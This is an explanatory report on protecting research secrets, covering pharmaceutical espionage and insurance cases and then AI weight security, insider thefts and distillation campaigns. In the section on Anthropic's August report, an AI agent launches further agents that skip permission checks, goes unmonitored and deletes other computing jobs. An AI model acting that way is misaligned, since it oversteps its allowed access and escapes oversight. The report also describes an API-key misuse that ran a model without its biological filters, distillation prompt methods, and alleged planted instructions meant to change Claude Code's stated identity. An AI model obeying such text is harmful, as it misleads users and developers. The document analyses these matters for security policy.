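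## Drug companies: stolen research, vaccine espionage and the Merck insurance case

Much of a drug company's most valuable property is information, such as the structure of a molecule, the results of failed experiments or the procedure for growing a protein in living cells. Patents make part of it public, and the company keeps the rest as trade secrets. South Korea requires chip makers to protect listed technologies, but American drug makers have no comparable duty. Regulators inspect their factories and check their trial data to protect patients, but let the companies decide how to keep research from rivals.

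### The GlaxoSmithKline documents

GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), a British drug company, employed Yu Xue as a scientist in Pennsylvania from 2006 to January 2016. She designed monoclonal antibodies, laboratory-made proteins that each attach to one target in the body. GSK hoped one of them would treat cancers whose cells carry too many HER3 receptors. GSK typically spent more than $1 billion developing such a product.

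While still at GSK, Xue founded Renopharma in China with Tao Li, Yan Mei and others, and took about 200 GSK documents for it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Yu Xue*, she emailed files from her work account to her personal one, forwarded them to her partners, and copied others onto a portable drive. In January 2015, Lucy Xi, another GSK scientist who was then married to Mei, sent him a summary of antibody research and told him it would help his future business, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Fourth Defendant Pleads Guilty to Stealing Trade Secrets from GlaxoSmithKline*. Li said that Chinese authorities had given Renopharma almost two million yuan (about $300,000) and free office space.

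GSK's code of conduct banned employees from keeping company data on USB devices or sending it to personal email accounts. Employees signed the code every year, took training on confidential information and saw a notice at each login that the company could monitor them. GSK also used document-control software to prevent theft. Yet prosecutors said the conspiracy ran from 2010 to 2016, which suggests that GSK relied more on its employees' promises than on checking what they sent.

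GSK chose, paid for and checked these measures itself, without needing official approval. This arrangement is easier to defend for cancer drugs than for fighter aircraft. GSK had a strong reason to prevent the theft, because a competing product would have hurt it more than anyone else. Outsiders might lose if theft made future research less profitable, but some patients might gain from a cheaper drug.

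### A loss of zero

Xue and Li each pleaded guilty in 2018 to one count of conspiracy to steal trade secrets. Xi later admitted stealing trade secrets, and Xue's twin sister, Tian, admitted conspiring to launder the expected profits. The twins' brother Gongda, a scientist at a Swiss research institute, had swapped his employer's cancer research for GSK's. A jury convicted him in 2022, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Swiss Scientist Convicted by Federal Jury of Conspiracy to Steal Trade Secrets*. By then, Mei was a fugitive in China.

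As in Su Bin's case, the sentences depended partly on the victim's loss. Everyone agreed that GSK's actual loss was zero, because Renopharma had neither made a profit nor sold anything based on GSK's information when the FBI arrested its founders. The dispute was over the loss the founders had intended to cause, which the prosecutors' economist put above $1 billion. Under the sentencing guidelines, a loss that large would have meant a recommended sentence of life imprisonment, but the plea agreements capped the terms at ten years for Xue and seven for Li.

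The guidelines define intended loss as the financial harm that a defendant "purposely sought to inflict". In *United States v. Xue* (2020), Judge Joel Slomsky of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found that prosecutors had proved only what the information cost to develop and what it would sell for, not that Xue and Li wanted to cause GSK a financial loss. Prosecutors pointed to Renopharma's efforts to attract investors, but Slomsky regarded its financial statements as puffery. He admitted that the result might seem "discomforting" and set the loss at zero.

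Pharmaphorum's *Fifth scientist convicted in GSK trade secrets case* reports that Xue was sentenced to eight months in prison in May 2021. Li was sentenced to the 59 days he had already served. The government appealed and lost. In *United States of America v. Yu Xue*, Chief Judge Chagares (2022) agreed that development cost cannot substitute for intended loss without evidence of what the thief wanted. He added that the gain a thief hoped for may sometimes help show intent to harm.

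This way of measuring loss works badly for strategic technology. The earlier the police stop a leak, the less damage prosecutors can prove. The guidelines also count only financial harm as loss, so damage to a country's security doesn't raise the figure, though a judge can consider it separately. Someone who steals for a foreign state usually wants to help that state and cares little about the victim's profits.

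### Spies and the vaccine race

In 2020 governments began to treat the security of drug research as their own concern. On 16 July British and Canadian cybersecurity agencies accused APT29, a hacking group they judged "almost certainly" part of Russian intelligence, of targeting organisations developing COVID-19 vaccines in Britain, Canada and the United States. They thought it highly likely that the group wanted to steal research, and the American NSA agreed with their assessment. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published the assessment in its *Advisory* (2020), with technical advice on detecting the group's malware.

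The NSA thought the hackers wanted to speed up Russia's vaccine rather than sabotage anyone else's. Officials also suggested the attacks had not been hugely successful, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Officials accuse the Kremlin of cyberattacks on COVID-19 vaccine-related targets*.

Days later American prosecutors published an indictment of two Chinese hackers, Li Xiaoyu and Dong Jiazhi. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged* alleges that the pair broke into the systems of hundreds of victims over more than ten years, sometimes for China's Ministry of State Security and sometimes for their own profit. It also alleges that in 2020 they probed the networks of companies working on COVID-19 vaccines, tests and treatments. According to BusinessWorld's *US accuses two Chinese nationals of hacking spree for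 COVID-19 data*, they tried to steal vaccine research from a Massachusetts biotech firm as early as 27 January, though it is unclear whether they took anything. Both men live in China, beyond the reach of American courts.

The ministry allegedly gave the hackers information about software flaws. But the hackers mostly got in through publicly known flaws, some so recent that many users had not yet installed the fix. As at the Adelaide subcontractor, prompt updates might have stopped some of these attacks, which is a problem for any rule that excuses a firm whenever a state is behind a theft.

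Not everyone thought stolen vaccine research mattered much. Anthony Fauci, a government infectious disease expert, told Congress that hackers would soon be able to read the trial results in a medical journal anyway. Keith Alexander, a former NSA director, replied that he would share the results and the vaccine with the world, but not the method used to develop it. *How the government is keeping hackers from disrupting coronavirus vaccine research*, a September 2020 CyberScoop report, quotes both men.

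Fauci was right about trial results, but companies rarely publish their manufacturing know-how in such detail. Still, a rival that learned to make a good vaccine sooner might have saved lives, even if the firm that lost the secret suffered. Tampering was a greater danger to the public than theft. Brett Goldstein, who ran the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service, worried that someone might alter trial data inside a company or on its way to the government. That could delay a working vaccine or get a harmful one approved, which would mostly hurt patients.

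### A break-in at the regulator

The best-documented vaccine breach happened at a public body, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) in Amsterdam, to which companies normally submit their research in order to sell a medicine across the European Union. In December 2020 the agency disclosed that hackers had accessed documents from Pfizer and BioNTech's application for their COVID-19 vaccine. BioNTech said nobody had breached its own systems or Pfizer's, The Independent reported.

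*Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine data modification and leak (2020)*, a case summary by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, describes how the hackers got into the agency's system. They sent selected employees emails that seemed to come from colleagues but carried malware, which let the hackers read the agency's messages. One message contained a file for setting up a new user's two-step login. The hackers linked that file to their own device, and the system then accepted them as an employee. They kept logging in for more than a month before anyone noticed.

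EMA found that the breach was limited to one IT application. In January 2021 some of the documents appeared online. EMA said that the individual emails were authentic, but that the hackers had combined material from different users and added titles in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines. By then the agency had recommended two vaccines, and the breach did not delay either.

The Dutch newspaper *De Volkskrant* quoted sources who said a Russian intelligence agency and Chinese spies were behind the attacks, Reuters reported in *Russian, Chinese hackers targeted Europe drug regulator* (2021). The sources thought the hackers were less interested in the vaccine's formula than in which countries had bought it and how much they had ordered, information that would help a competitor sell its own vaccine.

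Pfizer and BioNTech could have done little to prevent this. They had to hand over the documents to get approval and had no control over how the agency set up new users' logins. The EMA was the cheapest cost avoider and the only body in the affair with official power over the others. As far as is publicly known, it paid the companies nothing. A state that requires firms to share their secrets gives spies another place to look for them, so it needs a security standard for its own offices too.

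American officials took more care with the same step. For vaccines in the government's emergency programme, the application data went to the Food and Drug Administration on encrypted hard drives carried by armed federal agents, rather than by the usual electronic submission.

### Operation Warp Speed: help without a mandate

That programme was Operation Warp Speed, which the US government launched in May 2020 to develop, buy and distribute vaccines. Its security team, under an Army brigadier general, brought together agencies that had rarely worked with drug companies. The NSA, for instance, had never had a health lead.

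| Agency | What it provided |
|---|---|
| CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency | Scans of companies' internet-connected systems, technical signs of attacks, and help after incidents |
| NSA and other intelligence agencies | Information about foreign hackers |
| FBI | Investigations and work with targeted firms, including Moderna |
| DCSA, which oversees cleared defence contractors | Visits to advise on staff, buildings, suppliers and computers |
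| US Marshals Service | Armed escorts for vaccine shipments |

Some companies received classified briefings, and CISA assigned its own staff to a few of the most prominent. When hackers attacked one participant, the agency passed the technical details to the others. Defense Daily reported that, according to a CISA official, all the main companies and agencies in the programme received such services. General Michael McCurry, the head of the security team, summed up the approach as "inform, harden, monitor and prepare to respond" in the Pentagon article *Operation Warp Speed security team guards virus-fighting effort* (Simunaci, 2020).

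The health and defence departments signed a memorandum in June 2020, but an agreement between two departments cannot impose duties on private firms. Each agency used the powers it already had, such as CISA's power to give technical help to companies that asked for it. The programme assigned a lawyer to its security director, partly to keep the agencies within their intelligence powers. Individual supply contracts could include security terms, but no law set a standard for the whole industry. A vaccine supplier with no security clearance to lose could ignore DCSA's advice without penalty.

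Taxpayers paid for the agencies' work, and the companies kept paying for their own security staff. *Operation Warp Speed and the Countermeasures Acceleration Group* (2022), an account by the programme's defence staff, puts the programme's contracts and agreements at more than $46 billion. Hall and Packard, who led the writing, give no separate figure for security, but they warn that the operation had no real limit on resources and that some of its methods may not be feasible outside an emergency.

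There is little public evidence of how well it worked. Hall and Packard report more than 400 armed escort missions without a loss, but those missions protected lorries, not research. They also credit DCSA's advisers with 20 site visits and a lasting change in companies' security culture, but the visits took place after mid-May 2021, when Americans had already been receiving the vaccines for five months. CISA said in 2020 that it had warned companies about "a number" of attempts against them, but did not say how many had failed because of the warning. Nobody is known to have disrupted American vaccine production by hacking, though Russia and China may never have tried.

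The clearest benefit came from looking at the supply chain as a whole. Josh Corman, who worked on a CISA task force, found a tiny company that was one of the few makers of an ingredient in both the Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech vaccines. It employed no cybersecurity experts, according to I Am The Cavalry's *The COVID-19 vaccines weren't hacked* (2021). The firm may not have known it was a target for foreign states, and no vaccine maker had a reason to protect a supplier that its competitor also used, but the government could see the whole chain and afford to help.

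Alexander argued that a company on its own will always lose to a state, so the government has to help defend it. He had a commercial interest in the subject because he ran a cybersecurity business at the time, but RAND reached a similar view about the strongest attackers. Warp Speed showed that a government can provide this help quickly without first passing a law. But voluntary help may not be enough elsewhere. The vaccine makers had strong reasons to cooperate, because they were selling the government hundreds of millions of doses and working under intense public attention. A company that fears delay, or doesn't want intelligence agencies near its systems, might refuse.

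### NotPetya and Merck's insurers

In June 2017, malware called NotPetya hit the American drug maker Merck. Hackers had planted it in M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program that Merck used to send tax information to Ukraine's government. It infected 10,000 of Merck's machines within 90 seconds, 20,000 within five minutes and more than 40,000 in all, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Merck cyberattack damages don't fall within policy exclusion for hostile/warlike action* (2023). The malware displayed a ransom demand, but it was built to destroy data. The American and British governments later blamed Russia's military.

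Nobody is known to have obtained Merck's research this way, so this was destruction rather than a leak. It still raises the question of who pays when a foreign state harms a private company. Merck put its losses at about $1.4 billion and could not realistically collect from Russia. It had $1.75 billion of "all-risk" property insurance, which covers any cause of damage that the policy does not exclude (Gross, 2023, *Merck's War Exclusion Appeal Win May Shift Policy Language*).

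The policies excluded damage from "hostile or warlike action" by a government or sovereign power, in peace or war. Most of the 26 insurers cited this clause when they reserved the right not to pay, and Merck sued. Many settled, but eight were still disputing the claim when the case reached New Jersey's appeals court, according to Claims Journal's *N.J. Appeals Court Rules War Exclusion Doesn’t Apply to NotPetya Attack* (2023).

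The insurers argued that an attack by one state on another's economy is hostile in the ordinary sense of the word, and their consultant had concluded that Russia probably organised this one. The court rejected this argument on 1 May 2023. Courts read exclusions narrowly because the insurer wrote them and the customer paid for broad cover. K&L Gates' *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders* (2023) explains that the judges held that "hostile or warlike action" requires military action, and that ill will is not enough. An attack on a non-military company's accounting software did not qualify, even if a government had ordered it.

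The insurers appealed to New Jersey's Supreme Court. In January 2024, shortly before the hearing, Merck settled with the remaining insurers on undisclosed terms. The court therefore never ruled on the exclusion, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the $1.4 billion Merck recovered.

The appeal court decided only what some insurers had promised Merck in a contract, not who ought to bear losses caused by foreign states. Its decision depended on a clause written with conventional warfare in mind, and the insurers could word the next contract differently. For nuclear reactors, American law settles the question by statute, since the compulsory accident insurance excludes acts of war.

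Insurance also covered only Merck's own losses. The attack interrupted production of its vaccine Gardasil, which protects against cancers caused by a common virus, and Merck had to borrow doses from the US government's stockpile. This public reserve prevented some of the harm to Merck's customers.

### What Lloyd's excludes

Insurers began changing their contracts before the appeal ruling. In August 2022, months after Merck won in the trial court, the London insurance market Lloyd's set new rules for policies that cover only cyberattacks. Clifford Chance's *Lloyd's cyber war exclusion* (2023) says that from 31 March 2023 every such policy had to exclude losses from state-backed attacks, unless Lloyd's agreed otherwise.

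The required exclusion only had to cover war, declared or not, and state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities, according to Browne Jacobson's *State backed cyber attacks*. It would probably apply to an attack that shut down a country's power supply, but probably not to a foreign spy's break-in at one ordinary company.

Lloyd's feared that one attack could spread to thousands of customers at once, and warned that losses could "greatly exceed what the insurance market is able to absorb" (Insurance Journal, 2022). That concern is reasonable. Insurers can pay for a fire because other customers' buildings do not burn on the same day, but NotPetya hit companies in many countries within hours.

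Some insurers at Lloyd's complained that the rule put them at a disadvantage because it did not bind competitors elsewhere. Lloyd's revised its requirements in May 2024, after the market had developed various clauses, according to DAC Beachcroft's *State-backed cyber-attack exclusions* (2024). The exclusion now exists in many versions, so a buyer has to read each one closely to learn whether it is covered for attacks backed by a foreign state.

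To apply these clauses, someone must also establish who carried out an attack. Governments often base that judgement on secret intelligence and may take months to announce it, if at all. An insurer that wants to refuse a claim has to find its own evidence, as Merck's insurers did when they hired a consultant.

An insurer would struggle to argue that spies who stole a drug formula had impaired a state's security, but the argument would be much stronger if they had stolen a weapon design. The exclusion might therefore leave a firm without cover for the loss its government most wanted to avoid.

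Even a policy without such an exclusion may pay little after a theft of trade secrets. Cyber insurance typically covers the costs of breach investigations, system repairs and interrupted business, but often not the lost value of the secrets. Merck could show its insurers ruined computers and halted production, but GSK's computers kept working while Xue copied its files, and the parties in her case agreed that GSK had suffered no financial loss.

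## AI companies: how well model weights are guarded and what has been taken

A thief with enough computing power can use a stolen AI model immediately, whereas a drug based on a stolen antibody file still needs years of laboratory work and clinical trials before anyone can sell it.

### No confirmed theft of a leading model

The International AI Safety Report, written by a panel of experts from many countries, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. No developer is publicly known to have confirmed one since.

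Weights have also leaked without a break-in, after developers gave copies to people they did not control. In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a language model, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan. In January 2024 an employee at a customer of the French developer Mistral leaked a compressed copy of one of Mistral's older models. Neither model was the best of its time, and Meta soon gave away LLaMA's successor.

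The lack of a confirmed theft is only mildly reassuring. A state that had copied a frontier model would want to hide the theft, and could do so by running the model on its own computers. But terabytes of weights are harder to copy unnoticed than the 12 handwritten pages that left Samsung. It seems safe to conclude that such thefts are not routine, though some may have happened.

### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputer files

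In the most serious proven theft from an AI company, Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, took documents about the machines on which Google trains its models, not the weights. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages covered Google's own AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. According to the indictment, he first pasted the text into a notes program on his work laptop and converted it to PDF files, which helped him avoid detection.

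During the same period, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Prosecutors also alleged that Ding had a former intern swipe his badge at Google's offices while Ding was in China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, Ding downloaded the files to his own computer.

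According to the indictment, Google found the earlier uploads only at the end of that month, after it learned that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. That was more than a year and a half after the first upload. Google had monitoring software, as GSK did, but Ding seems to have got round it simply by changing the file format.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, or stealing them to benefit a foreign government. The FBI called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).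 Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that he upheld the theft counts but described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

The evidence on Ding's motives was mixed. He had promised to help China's computing infrastructure catch up with the rest of the world when he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai. But Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Department official, told The Wire China that Ding had also advertised the technology to investors. That suggests he was a founder looking for money, since a spy would probably have kept quiet. Ding is not publicly known to have passed the files to anyone else.

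On 1 September Chhabria sentenced the former Google engineer to a year in prison less one day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Chen Li-ming received ten years in the TSMC case, partly because Taiwan's law, unlike the American espionage charge, does not always require a link to a foreign government.

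Ding is appealing what remains of his conviction. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the State Department sanctioned his business network in October. Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, reports that the sanctions covered five Chinese entities. In both this case and Fujian Jinhua's, the government used an administrative measure as well as a criminal case that fell short of what prosecutors wanted. The measure came after the criminal case against Ding but before the one against Jinhua.

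Prosecutors did not charge Google, which said it had cooperated with them. No American rule set a minimum standard that Google had to meet in guarding the files.

### Intruders at OpenAI

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The *New York Times* reported in July 2024 that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and they believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

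They may have been right about the hacker, but identifying an intruder often takes intelligence that only a state has, so the company was poorly placed to decide alone that the government didn't need to know. A defence contractor that found an intruder among its sensitive files would have had to tell the Pentagon within 72 hours, whoever it thought was responsible. After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI researcher, wrote to the board that the company was not doing enough to stop foreign states from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later dismissed him, for reasons it said were unrelated, and disputed his description of its security.

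In September 2026 a small firm called Hacktron broke into OpenAI. This suggests that an attacker does not always need a state's resources to get into a leading AI company, although once inside it would still have to reach the model weights.

Later that month OpenAI's staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Its contents were encrypted. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which draws on the Justice Department's announcement, prosecutors say that an OpenAI engineer had installed it about two days earlier and that security staff later found a similar device in a bag he had left in another room. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that officials believe he wanted to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology.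 A court has ordered him to stay in custody. He is charged with intercepting conversations, not with spying for a government, and is presumed innocent.

If the allegation is true, OpenAI caught this insider far faster than Google caught Ding. The case also shows a limit of any standard that covers only weights, because someone who copies no files can still hear executives discuss methods and plans that could save a rival months of research.

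### Contractors who used Mythos

In April 2026 the press reported that people had used Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without permission. A risk report Anthropic published in August described an April incident that may be the same one. A few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to a model. They used several models outside their assigned work. One of these models, Mythos Preview, was exposed for about two weeks and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

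Anthropic learned of the route from an outside tip, so its own monitoring had missed the contractors. It closed the route the same day. The contractors took no weights or customer data and never entered the company's core network.

Whether this was a leak depends on who the contractors were and what they did with the access. Someone with an access key can use the model only until the key stops working, although by then they may have saved enough of its answers to train another model by distillation. Copying the weights lets someone keep the model permanently and remove its safeguards. Security rules that focus on weights therefore protect the more dangerous target, but a supplier that handles keys carelessly can still give a rival temporary use of a frontier model.

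### How strong the protection is

Security reviews rated OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the *Financial Times* reported on 4 December 2026. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies, said neither had fully reached SL3. According to Faisal, Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the companies' spending on security did not match what they said about the dangers of their models, and that the government should require more.

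Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is partly fair, because an outsider can't see how a company limits access to its weights and might miss strong defences as easily as weak ones. The newspaper also got the ratings secondhand, from two people familiar with the reviews.

Yet Anthropic's own August report supports a similar conclusion. According to a security blog's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company designed its protection to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers who chain together software flaws that nobody else knows about. Anthropic says that no frontier developer can yet stop such state attackers. The existing defences probably stop some state attacks, because state hackers do not always need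 unknown flaws. The two Chinese hackers who targeted drug companies mostly used known ones.

The report lists ten controls on weights. One caps how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. If a model's weights filled two terabytes and the cap were one megabyte a second, copying them would take about 23 days, which gives defenders time to notice. A cap is less effective on computers that answer customers, because a thief can hide a slow copy among millions of legitimate replies. Another control requires two people to approve access to the weights, so bribing one employee is not enough. Computers also run only approved software, and privileged users of cloud systems must prove their identity again every hour, which limits what an intruder can do with a stolen login.

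Outsiders cannot easily judge how well these controls work. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten and did not say which six. It had good reason to, since a list of weaknesses would help thieves, but the public then has to trust the company's account or someone who has read the full version. Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), includes procedures for redacting risk reports and for having outsiders review them.

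AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, are a new kind of insider. The August report describes an incident in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions that nobody had revisited, the agent launched further agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and Anthropic was not monitoring any of them. The company found out only because one of them deleted a large number of other computing jobs, apparently by mistake. Nobody stole anything, but an outsider who took control of such an agent could have used its access without recruiting an employee, and might have gone unnoticed by not deleting anything.

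Anthropic also expects its model weights to become harder to protect. It keeps adding computing capacity at providers whose security varies. And according to ai.rud.is, stealing weights becomes a relatively more attractive way to get an unrestricted model as developers check customers more strictly and make distillation harder.

### What the companies promise

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the independent research organisation METR, found commitments on weight security in 11 companies' policies. These commitments differ widely in what they promise and in how easily an outsider could tell whether the company has kept them.

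| Developer | Policy | Main promise on securing weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ASL-3 standard, in use since May 2025 | Stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 version | Recommends SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for those that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for those that could automate it |
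| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 version | Security controls for models with "High" capability; no further development of "Critical" ones until a suitable standard exists |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 version | Protection against hacking, which for the most dangerous models goes as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 version | Stop a motivated attacker who does not work for a state |

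Google DeepMind's policy is the easiest to compare with RAND's scale because it uses the same levels. But it presents them as recommendations for the whole industry, and the company says its own adoption may depend on what other developers do. OpenAI describes types of control but does not name the strongest attacker they should defeat. Meta's wording allows it to stop adding protection when doing more becomes commercially impractical. In Gordon and Loeb's model, a firm acting in its own interest would stop at roughly that point anyway.

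Anthropic's ASL-3 is its own standard, separate from RAND's SL3. In 2025 Anthropic described it as protection against non-state attackers. Shortly before first applying it to a model, the company narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered attacks by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic was open about the change, but it shows that a voluntary standard is weak because the firm that has to meet it can also rewrite it.

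Developers also usually rent much of their computing power. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that weights can be no safer than the company whose computers hold them. Anthropic rents from Amazon and Google, which both develop competing models. If its security standard covers corporate spies, it has to cover spies at those companies who can physically reach the machines. The essay's conclusion that Anthropic is probably breaking its commitments rests on an outsider's estimate of what the two companies could do, and there is no public evidence that either has tried to steal the weights. But its basic point is sound, so a developer cannot meet a high standard unless its provider does too.

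Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, from early 2026, separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks every developer should have to do. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the policy recommends SL4 and protection against insiders, including the chief executive, for the whole industry. This is more candid than promising SL4 and failing to deliver it. Anthropic still provides less protection than it considers necessary, and it does not expect to close that gap on its own.

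For most of their history, AI companies have set their own security standards, paid to meet them and decided who would check them. New laws have begun to change this.

### What SL4 and SL5 would take

RAND expected the strongest protection to take years to develop, and in 2024 it urged companies to start immediately on three projects with long lead times.

The first is the isolated network that SL5 requires for training and research. Staff must bring in software and data through a few controlled points and inspect them on the way. The second is a physical limit on the connections between the weights and the outside world. An intruder who gains control of a system can turn off a software limit but cannot make a slow cable faster. The third is hardware that lets people use a model without seeing its weights. Banks already protect their encryption keys in a similar way, with sealed devices that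 perform calculations with a key but never reveal it. Doing this for a model that runs on thousands of chips at once is much harder.

A developer can design the isolated network on its own, but it needs chip designers such as Nvidia to build the protection into the hardware and data-centre owners to install that hardware. A rich developer can buy this help, or at least ask for it in its contracts.

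Other parts, such as checks of engineers against intelligence files, can only come from a government. A company does not know which of its suppliers a foreign service has infiltrated. It may hire excellent hackers to test its defences, but they will lack the secret methods of the best intelligence agencies, so passing their test does little to show that the company meets SL5. No private firm can lawfully retaliate against a foreign service or threaten to.

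There is no widely accepted public estimate of what either level would cost. Buildings and equipment may not be the largest expense. Researchers on an isolated network cannot freely download new tools or work from home, and every experiment takes longer. Strict vetting would also exclude some of the foreign scientists American AI companies rely on. Managers competing with other developers may worry more about losing months than about paying for guards. Models in production are also hard to protect, because a company can earn money from them only by keeping a copy of the weights connected to its customers.

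### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The purpose was to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research continued.

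The timing makes sense for security. A developer has to protect a model's weights from early in training, because a thief can copy an unfinished model, and large changes to a computing cluster are easier to make before a training run than during one. But six weeks is far too short to build an isolated network or design new chips. The delay might help Anthropic close gaps around SL3, though it does nothing to protect existing models.

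The six-week delay gives a rough idea of how much time security can take. Anthropic accepted it voluntarily while its competitors had no obligation to wait, which is some evidence that a company in a race will sometimes slow down to protect its technology. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic said how much of the delay was for security and had an outsider confirm what it fixed.

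## Distillation: copying a model's abilities through its public service

The controls that keep a model's weights inside a company do not stop a rival from opening an account, asking the model questions and training its own model on the answers.

### How answers become training data

A language model learns by adjusting its weights until it predicts its training text well. If that text consists of a stronger model's answers, the weaker model learns to answer in a similar way. Someone who wants a model to get better at fixing software can write thousands of prompts about faulty programs, send them to the stronger model, throw out the bad answers and train the weaker model on the rest. This works even if the two models have different designs.

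Final answers are less useful for distillation than the reasoning behind them. Recent models work through a hard problem in steps before they reply, and developers often hide those steps. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a way round this. Prompts that Anthropic traced to the Chinese developer DeepSeek asked Anthropic's model, Claude, to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. Other prompts had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme. A developer can use such grades in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its better attempts at tasks.

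The distiller pays for the model's answers but not for the research behind them. It still needs a competent model to start from and enough chips to train it, so distillation is slower and less complete than stealing the weights, but it requires no break-in.

### What Anthropic and the US government allege

Most of the published figures come from Anthropic. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reports that in June the company wrote to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, about a larger campaign by operators affiliated with Alibaba. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation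 Attacks* (2026) relays a still higher figure for Alibaba from September.

| Accused company | When Anthropic reported it | Exchanges | Main abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers |
| Moonshot AI | February 2026 | over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, using software tools |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | over 13 million | Coding, using software tools |
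| Alibaba | June 2026 | over 28.8 million | Software engineering, long independent tasks |
| Alibaba | September 2026 | 151 million | Step-by-step reasoning |

The September figure may include the exchanges from June. It may also reflect better detection as well as more distillation.

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly bought access from resellers that run large networks of false accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' prompts with other customers' requests. The Alibaba campaign in the June letter lasted 45 days and used almost 25,000 accounts, or about 26 exchanges per account per day, which is as many as a busy programmer might send. To detect the campaign, someone would have had to compare accounts and notice that thousands were sending variations of the same request.

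Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, payment methods and other data attached to the requests. It traced some accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new version of Claude during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new version within 24 hours.

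Other American developers have made similar complaints. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" in a 12 February memo to a House committee, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Google described an attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini model.

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI backed the companies in a joint advisory, AA26-251A, that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They said the six had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". That is a weaker claim than saying Beijing ordered the extraction. The agencies also accused MiniMax of planting instructions meant to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that it was a MiniMax product.

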